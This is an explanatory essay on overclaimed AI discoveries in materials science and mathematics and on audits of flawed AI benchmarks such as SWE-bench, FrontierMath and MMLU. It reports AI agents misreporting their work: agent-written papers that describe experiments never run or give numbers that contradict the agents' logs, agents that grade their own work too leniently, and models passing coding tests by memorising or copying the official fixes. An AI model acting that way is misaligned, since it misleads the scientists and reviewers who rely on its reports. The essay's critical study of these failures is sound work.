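Szymanski and colleagues replied formally in *Author Correction* (2026), more than two years after the original paper. They write that their claims of novelty were "subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. Lenat had used "new" in much the same way about his program AM, but he explained that meaning in his thesis. The A-Lab paper's title originally referred to "novel materials", which most readers would have taken to mean new to science, and now refers to "inorganic materials".

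Szymanski and colleagues also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the platform. They re-analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand and reported that the platform had been right about 36 and that four were inconclusive. *Nature* had reviewers assess this re-analysis.

The two groups now agree about novelty but still disagree about what the robots made. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as making the target. A disordered crystal can contain the same elements in the same proportions as the ordered one, so it counts as a success if the laboratory is testing recipes but not if it is claiming a new structure. Either way, this is a fairly clear case of honest overclaiming, because the group that made the claim published the measurements its critics used.

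### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

At the same time, Google DeepMind made a much larger claim, reporting that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new stable crystals. Nobody can make and measure that many, so the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed a sample and found little in it that was new, credible and useful. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* puts the sample at 250 compounds and, more harshly, calls the dataset "mostly junk". Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the list and noticed the same problem with ordered structures as in the A-Lab's targets.

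A sample can support a low opinion of the whole list without ruling out valuable finds. Suppose that none of 250 randomly chosen compounds was worth making. The true share could still be as high as about

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2 per cent

at 95 per cent confidence, which would be thousands of compounds in a list this long. A chemist would still have no way to pick them out without checking.

Google DeepMind stood by its paper, which reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that GNoME can identify stable crystals, but weaker evidence that it can discover new ones, because those laboratories made the structures without it.

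### How "open" became "unsolved"

The A-Lab had counted a compound as new if it was missing from a catalogue. In October 2025, staff at OpenAI made much the same mistake with mathematical problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made partial progress on 11 more. *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts that GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

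On Bloom's website, "open" meant that he did not know of a paper with a solution. That is a sensible rule for one person keeping a long list. Someone may have solved a problem decades ago in a paper that never mentions Erdős, perhaps as a step towards something else. The claim then grew in stages:

1. Bloom lists the problem as open because he has not seen the paper.
2. GPT-5 searches the literature and finds the paper.
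3. A researcher reports that GPT-5 has found the solution to an open problem.
4. A colleague or reader takes "open" to mean that nobody had solved it, and "found" to mean that GPT-5 worked out the answer.

The sentence in step 3 is true if the reader knows what Bloom means by "open". Weil replaced "open" with "previously unsolved", which made the sentence false, and he deleted his post after Bloom corrected it. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had posted similar claims, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but said this was still valuable because such searches are hard. He was right, and Bloom could use the papers to update his list.

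Weil probably believed his claim, since anyone could check it against the papers and Bloom was certain to see it. Bloom could correct it quickly because he knew what his own label meant. A mathematician who checked the ten solutions line by line, but not when they were written, would have found nothing wrong.

### Nine mathematicians and one proof

OpenAI's later claims in mathematics were about new proofs, which the company could not simply grade itself. In early 2026, mathematicians gave AI developers a set of research problems called First Proof. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James Lee says that a model still in training had solved two of the problems and "in our estimation" at least three more. Experts needed days to check such submissions.

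In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. It concerns n points on a plane and asks how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs, and a suitable square grid gives somewhat more. Let u(n) be the largest possible number. Erdős conjectured that u(n) hardly grows faster than n itself, so that for any ε above zero, however small,

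u(n) ≤ n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough. To disprove this, it is enough to find some fixed δ above zero and arrangements of ever more points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs.

The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification* notes that Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, is listed as a co-author of the companion paper. His involvement makes the result more convincing because he had shown he would contradict OpenAI in public.

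Specialists commented on how the proof related to earlier work as well as on whether it was valid. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reproduces a mathematician's remark that closely related ideas already existed in the literature and that the model's paper did not properly cite them. The result was still new and correct, but the earlier ideas affect how much of the invention a reader should credit to the model. Only someone who knew the earlier work could have pointed this out.

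### One sign error in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which reported progress on 372 problems. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. One of the manuscripts, on "Weil classes", dealt with a question in algebraic geometry. (These are named after the mathematician André Weil, not the executive.)

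OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. It also revised 14 others, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing one outdated citation. A spokesperson said the company welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians, would correct errors promptly and would withdraw papers it could not repair. It is unclear from the statement whether an outsider or someone at OpenAI found the sign error.

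Most of the results stand. Only 0.4 per cent of the manuscripts were withdrawn, and 2.4 per cent were either withdrawn or revised. Reviewers had only had the papers for a day, so these figures are not a final error rate. One wrong sign caused all three withdrawals, so counting withdrawals overstates the number of separate mistakes behind them. The collection averages nearly two manuscripts per problem, so many of its papers probably depend on others.

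*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". The three withdrawn papers were overclaims because each stated a result that its argument did not establish, but the company had told readers which results might contain such errors.

The number of problems attempted also matters, because a small rate of undetected mistakes can produce many false discoveries when a system tries thousands of problems and publishes only its apparent successes. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In an invented example, a model solves 360 of 4,000 problems, and on 1 per cent of the other 3,640 it produces a false proof that its developers miss. They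 would publish about 36 false proofs along with the 360 correct ones, so about one in eleven would be wrong. OpenAI's collection seems to have been much cleaner than that.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a computer language in which people, and now AI models, can write a theorem and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. The kernel rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign, so the three withdrawn manuscripts almost certainly had no complete proof in Lean.

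OpenAI had used Lean for an earlier and smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026). A model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model wrote each argument in Lean. Readers who trust Lean's kernel do not have to trust the model or OpenAI about whether these proofs are valid.

Specialists still have to look at what Lean's kernel was given to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel's check does not cover, including extra axioms and shortcuts. Lean's standard library of mathematics rests on three axioms, and a file that adds another is assuming something it may need to prove. A reader can find an added axiom with a single command. Shortcuts include the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

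The third is harder to check. The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether that statement means the same as the conjecture. Suppose someone claims to have found whole numbers a, b and c with

a³ + b³ = c³

Mathematicians have known for centuries that no positive whole numbers satisfy this equation. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if the formal statement requires only natural numbers, 0, 1 and 1 will do. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the claimant would have discovered nothing. A slip like this can be much harder to see in a real conjecture with pages of definitions.

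| Fault | Does a complete Lean proof rule it out? | How a person can find it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong sign in the argument | Yes | Reading the proof line by line |
| An added axiom | No | Listing the axioms used |
| A formal statement that differs from the conjecture | No | Comparing the two |
| An existing solution in an old paper | No | Knowing or searching the literature |
| Earlier ideas without credit | No | Knowing the literature |

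Checking the proof in Lean would have caught the sign error but not Weil's mistake, because the ten old solutions could all have been valid. Bloom's knowledge of Erdős problems, in turn, would not have helped him much with a sign error in a long argument about algebraic geometry. A new theorem therefore needs both a formal check and review by a specialist.

Formal checking still saves specialists a great deal of work, because they can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which may be a page or two of a long manuscript, instead of following the whole argument. Chemists have no equivalent, since no program can confirm from first principles that the powder in a crucible is the compound on the label.

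### Research papers by AI agents

Most research papers report experiments that the reader did not see, so they are more like the A-Lab's paper than like a proof. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write such papers honestly. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, most of whom work or had worked at US national laboratories. The scientists supplied 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and an unpublished follow-up idea for each. All the experiments could run on a computer.

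The scientists also stated in advance what a follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model drafted detailed marking schemes from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Nine agents then attempted all 15 projects, with the original code and data, access to the internet and no time limit. They took about 14 hours per paper. Every paper had to meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the work contains no invention and no claims that a reader cannot trace to the records.
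- Completeness: the paper and code include everything the task requires.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's standard.

None of the 135 papers met all three criteria, and 114 failed on integrity. These most often described work the agent had never done, gave a method that did not match the code, or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own logs. The agents had received the rules beforehand, including that numbers must trace to a log. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

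The headline figure depends on a strict rule, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. If a marking scheme had 20 items and a paper had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each, it would pass them all with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so nearly two-thirds of such papers would fail. This strictness is harsh for completeness but reasonable for integrity, since one invented experiment is enough to make a paper untrustworthy. The figure of 114 therefore shows that serious faults or smaller mismatches were very common, but it does not mean that 114 papers were mostly fiction.

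GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, not the scientists. It also wrote 15 of them and came first. It may have been the best agent, but a model can also be lenient towards work that resembles its own. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later study of the same 135 papers, explains that the judge graded each paper four times and that the benchmark combined the verdicts. Repeated grading would not remove a consistent preference, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

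EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) adds that in 58 of 64 cases where agents assessed their own work, reviewers found the assessment too lenient. Von Osten and Lenat also judged their own subjects too generously. We don't need to settle whether an agent sincerely believes its paper, because the danger of an honest overclaim arises when a scientist trusts the agent and submits the paper under a human name. The manuscript may show no sign of trouble, because the evidence against it is in the logs and the code.

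Reviewers often do not get those records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, most of them based on language models. The developers of 83 per cent had released code, but only 38 per cent (nine systems) had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Also, only 38 per cent reported any method for checking that their findings were new. This last figure is less certain, because two people coding the same systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

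### The supply of reviewers

Specialist review takes time from people who have other work, and AI systems can now produce claims much faster than those people can check them. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find its ten results of August 2026 would cost about $2,000 in total at its own prices. If every manuscript in the October release received as many reviewers as the unit distance proof, it would require

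722 × 9 = 6,498

separate reviews, each by someone who knows the field. The A-Lab raised the same problem on a smaller scale. Leeman and colleagues submitted their critique about two months after the A-Lab paper appeared. At the reported rate of 41 materials in 17 days, the robots could have claimed roughly 150 more in that time.

Reviewers also get little reward. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* cites a finding that after a study fails to replicate, only 3 per cent of the articles citing the study mention the failure. Leeman and colleagues at least prompted a correction, but the claim of novelty stood unchanged in the original paper for two years.

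Some mathematicians object to being asked to review at all. According to 金融界, a group of professional mathematicians who campaign to protect mathematics from AI complained that nobody had requested the October manuscripts, and called releasing over 700 documents at once a display of power. The campaigners urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, reposted their statement. A separate advisory group, which OpenAI had helped to assemble, asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed systems. TechSpot reported that OpenAI followed the advisory group's advice on how to publish but refused to stop the testing, saying that it needed to keep evaluating its models on mathematics. If many specialists withdrew, OpenAI could still check proofs in Lean, but it would have fewer people to tell it whether a statement was the right one or whether somebody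 had already proved it.

Developers can reduce the work they leave to reviewers. They can release a formal proof with each theorem, as OpenAI did in August, and publish the logs of each experiment so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct what happened. They can also search for earlier work before they announce anything. In 2025, GPT-5 found ten papers that the keeper of the list had missed, and a developer could use the same kind of search to test its own claim of novelty.

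## Audits of the tests, and corrections that were wrong

A faulty benchmark misleads everyone who uses it, including developers who run it properly and report their results accurately. The remedy is an audit, an item-by-item inspection of the test, much like Leeman and colleagues' inspection of the A-Lab's products. But auditors can also be wrong about which items are faulty and what the scores should have been. OpenAI, for example, corrected a popular programming test, later gave it up as flawed, and recommended a replacement that it soon had to give up too.

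### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 public software projects. A model gets the code as it was before the fix, with a description of the problem, and writes its own fix. It succeeds if the new code passes two sets of hidden tests, one that checks the problem is fixed and one that checks nothing else has broken.

The projects' own programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix can work and still fail them. To filter out tasks with this flaw, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure of a model's ability to solve real software problems. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the set was flawed.

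By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was responsible, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

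| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests insist on a detail that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
| The tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One of the faulty problems comes from Pylint, a program that checks code written in the language Python:

1. A user complains that Pylint's diagrams ignore type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds.
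2. A programmer on the project fixes this, and happens to put part of the work in a new function named `get_annotation`.
3. The programmer's tests start by importing `get_annotation`.
4. A model that has seen only the complaint fixes the diagrams, but gives its function another name.
5. The import fails, the tests never run, and the model gets no credit.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's estimate. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models seemed to be close to the ceiling.

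However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score on the whole test. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models to find out what they had memorized from the test. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least one official fix, and Gemini did so from little more than the problem's identification number. Part of GPT-5.2's answer could have come from a hint. GPT-5's prompt had included the statement that a function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and the fix is to stop early in that case. But GPT-5.2's answer also included the official fix's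 password check, which the hint did not mention. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems the models had memorized, so nobody can say how much memorization added to their scores.

The audit was also more likely to find tests that were too strict than tests that were too weak, because OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed. Tests that are too weak let bad fixes through, so they mostly belong to problems that models pass.

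METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent approval therefore scored 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones.

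With only 47 human fixes, the 68 per cent could be off by 13 points either way, so the example model's corrected score could be anywhere from 42 to 62. The maintainers could also reject a fix for untidy code, and SWE-bench is not meant to measure tidiness. The gap is therefore evidence against reading a score of 80 per cent as "would do 80 per cent of a programmer's job", but it is weaker evidence that the fixes did not work.

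### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test by Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objected, citing an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems done with help from Claude.

According to the post, many tests barely checked the feature they were meant to test. In one problem, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests required a wrong answer. The project had once built an "is not one of" operator that behaved like "is one of", and Scale AI had collected the tests as they stood before anyone noticed the mistake. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test expected "false".

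OpenAI did its own audit some months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* came out on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter went through all 731 public problems and flagged 286. OpenAI then had two groups review the 286 separately:

| Reviewers | Problems judged broken | Share of all 731 |
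|---|---|---|
| AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per problem | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the test was broken and retracted its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description asked for one space and the hidden test expected two.

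The design was better than February's because two kinds of reviewer worked in parallel, and their disagreement gives some idea of the uncertainty. But nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter passed, so the true number of broken problems could be higher. The engineers named weak tests as a problem's main fault more than twice as often as the agents did (9.4 per cent of the benchmark against 4.1).

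The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. That is hard to square with a test that is 30 per cent broken, if "broken" means that good solutions fail. A score of 80.3 per cent is 587 problems. By the agents' count only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least

587 − 531 = 56

broken ones. Weak tests could explain about 30 of those. The model must have passed the other 26 or more in spite of strict tests or misleading descriptions, perhaps by luck, by remembering the official fix or by finding it. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index in June because some models were copying the solution from the project's history of changes, as The Decoder reported. So the score was too low for some problems and too high for others, and nobody can tell from the total which kind of error was larger.

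OpenAI had something to gain from retiring the test. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook a version of Anthropic's Claude Code. This doesn't make the audit wrong, and the critic on LessWrong had found many of the same faults. But the audit would be easier to check if OpenAI had published its verdict on each problem.

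### Wrong answer keys

Mathematics tests have a simpler kind of fault, which is that the official answer may be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After people had checked them, Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes:

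| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Mathematicians wrote and vetted these problems, but all except twelve are secret, so few outsiders could notice a mistake. In January, Epoch AI had recorded faults in only two Tier 4 problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. A systematic review five months later found faults in 19.

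The old scores almost certainly understated what models could do. The answer to a FrontierMath problem is often one particular number, and a model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the key. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3 before the correction. If every error had cost it a right answer, it would have been solving

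50 ÷ 57 ≈ 88 per cent

of the sound problems. That is an upper limit, because some of the errors were probably milder.

Similar faults affect MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes an expert review called MMLU-Redux, which found errors ranging from missing context to simple slips, such as recording an answer as C when the source gave B. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for more errors. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models from three companies and picked out the 69 on which all 12 models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one.

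The answer key was wrong in all 63 cases that Yue and Vance could settle. One question was what happens to net exports and GDP when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The purchase does lower net exports, but it raises spending by the same amount, so GDP does not change, as all 12 models answered. Experts had already corrected 34 of the 63 answers for MMLU-Redux, so the result does not rest only on Yue and Vance's judgement.

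Correcting these keys changes little. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases, so each model gains

61 ÷ 5,406 ≈ 1.1 points

and their order stays exactly the same. Wrong keys change a ranking only when models disagree about the answer, and this method cannot find those. It would have missed 51 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already identified in these questions.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

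Models can agree on a wrong answer, so the MMLU findings don't mean that a key is wrong whenever models agree against it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) studied three models on questions about pictures. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 26 or 27 per cent expected if their mistakes were unrelated. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong in 13 to 22 per cent of cases on three tests, and in 79 per cent on a much harder one. Some of the answers marked wrong may be faults in the keys, but probably not most of the 79 per cent.

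The difficulty of the test probably explains the difference. Strong models can answer nearly everything in MMLU, so a question they all miss is suspicious. A test for specialists has many questions that the models all miss because they share a misconception.

*From Small to Large* (2026) took better precautions in an audit of medical questions. The auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It judged 612 questions, including 60 that all twelve tested models had answered correctly, without seeing which questions those were or what the models had answered. A second reviewer, told to defend the official answer key, re-examined the auditor's 136 objections and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and hardly changed the models' ranking.

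The 60 easy questions are a control that OpenAI's first audit lacked. If auditors look only at questions that models fail and discard the faulty ones, scores can only go up. The second reviewer may have added less than this control. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to argue the other side changed none of 746 unanimous answers, but contrary evidence from documents overturned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong ones and at most 5.5 per cent of the right ones. A model that reviews an answer key should therefore have textbooks or papers to check it against.

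### The Illusion of Thinking

Some corrections apply to a whole class of claims. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They tested the models on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder, rather than on mathematics problems, which might be in the training data. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Many readers took this as proof that the models do not reason.

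One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

2ⁿ − 1

moves, and the models had to list them all. Another was a river crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the AI model Claude Opus as its first author. The reply made three objections:

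- The longest Hanoi solutions do not fit into the models' output limit.
- The river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so models had failed for not solving impossible puzzles.
- When asked for a short program that prints the Hanoi moves, models did well even with 15 discs.

The objection to the river-crossing puzzles is correct and serious. Some of them had no solution, and running a solver first would have shown this. But some models had already failed on the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved.

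The output limit explains less than Lawsen suggested. It was 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) for some of the models. At an assumed ten tokens a move, that leaves room for 6,400 moves, enough for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). The largest puzzles in the study were therefore impossible to answer in full, but the models were already failing at around ten discs, which takes 1,023 moves. Lawsen's estimate made the problem look far worse because it assumed that the output grew with the square of the number of moves. He later explained that he had written the piece as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but by then people were citing it as a refutation.

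Asking for a program instead of the moves changes the task. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so a model can write the program from memory. Carrying out a thousand moves without an error requires a different ability, and Apple's team had found that giving models the procedure did not help them do it.

A better explanation of the collapse is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is

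0.999¹²⁷ ≈ 0.88 with 7 discs

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36 with 10 discs

0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.02 with 12 discs

so its score collapses even though it is exactly as good at each move as before. This does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, which remains the most interesting of Apple's findings.

In July 2025 a Spanish team including Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and Manuel Cebrian reran both puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let models solve the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, and the models still struggled at around eight discs. On river crossings that have a solution, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Crossings that large need a boat that holds at least four, which makes the puzzle much more repetitive, so the rerun changed more than Apple's mistake. The results support Apple on Hanoi and Lawsen on river crossing.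 Neither result shows that models cannot reason, since most people would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

Later models may well do better, but that would not make the original finding wrong. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models from 2024 to 2026. They classified a finding as expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained, and 44 per cent had expired, including five of the nine about reasoning. An expired finding may have been true of models that hardly anyone uses now, whereas Apple's impossible river crossings were a mistake when they were published.

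### Emergent abilities

An earlier dispute arose from the same arithmetic of small errors. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks accuracy stayed near zero as models grew, then rose steeply. This worried people who wanted to predict what the next model could do.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has L parts, a model gets each right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, then

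accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer with ten parts:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but a graph of the right-hand one looks like an ability that appears suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the jumps mostly became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

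Wei replied that people often want exact answers. If a sum comes to 5,183, an answer of 5,193 has three of the four digits right but is useless to an accountant. He had also pointed out in his 2022 paper that a smoother measure could improve while accuracy stayed flat. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size. On some tasks, even with a smooth measure, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level and then improved. This is evidence that scoring does not explain every jump.

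Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the reported ones were probably products of the analysis. Some people who cited them dropped this qualification, which turned a sound correction into an overclaim. The correction is still a useful warning that a steep curve on an all-or-nothing score is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model. But a user cannot tell from a smooth curve on another measure when the model will start to get whole answers right. In a later paper, Schaeffer and colleagues found this hard to predict for multiple-choice tests, because it depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

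### Publishing the audit with the score

Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about AI coding agents, proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Each published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the test, what they removed, any unstated requirements in the hidden tests, the precautions against leakage, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, that part would get its own score. Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private tests as well. He points out that OpenAI did not publish either audit's verdicts on individual problems.

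Benchmark papers fall well short of fully describing how they ran their tests. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how complete these descriptions were. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. Ghaderi did all the scoring alone, in one pass, and warns that disclosure does not make a result trustworthy.

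Reviewing is the main cost. OpenAI's engineers did about 5,100 reviews to build SWE-bench Verified, at least 828 for the February audit and 1,430 for the audit of SWE-Bench Pro. If each review took an hour and cost $100, which is a guess, that last audit cost about $143,000. A large AI company can easily afford that, but many university groups that build benchmarks cannot. Models can do some of the work, as they did for OpenAI and Epoch AI. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes another way to find suspect questions, so that people don't have to read every question.

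Ganhotra's case is strongest for publishing audits that someone has already paid for, since publishing them costs little. Secret tests are an exception, because listing their hidden requirements would give away part of the answers. Their owners could publish the totals and show the details to an independent auditor. Reporting a second score for the clean part of a test also has a risk, since companies could advertise whichever score is higher.

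An audit trail would also let outsiders check the corrections. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two leaderboards for AI agents using only the records their maintainers had published. In an airline customer-service benchmark, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks involving the airline's database. The general agent often ended its conversations without triggering the grading, so the software graded only about half of them and recorded the rest as failures. Grading the ungraded half by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap.

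Liu also examined regradings of old records with newer software. One regrading applied a correct fix that the maintainers had announced, and it changed the order of a leaderboard. In another, the newer software misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error, so the older scores were the valid ones.

A correction therefore needs the same checks as the claim it corrects. Apple's team could have run a solver on its river-crossing puzzles, and Lawsen could have compared his formula with the length of a real answer. Liu proposes that when scores are regraded, maintainers record which version of the grading software produced each score and publish a list of every result that changed. A reader who saw that four files had lost 59 points or more would know to check those files.
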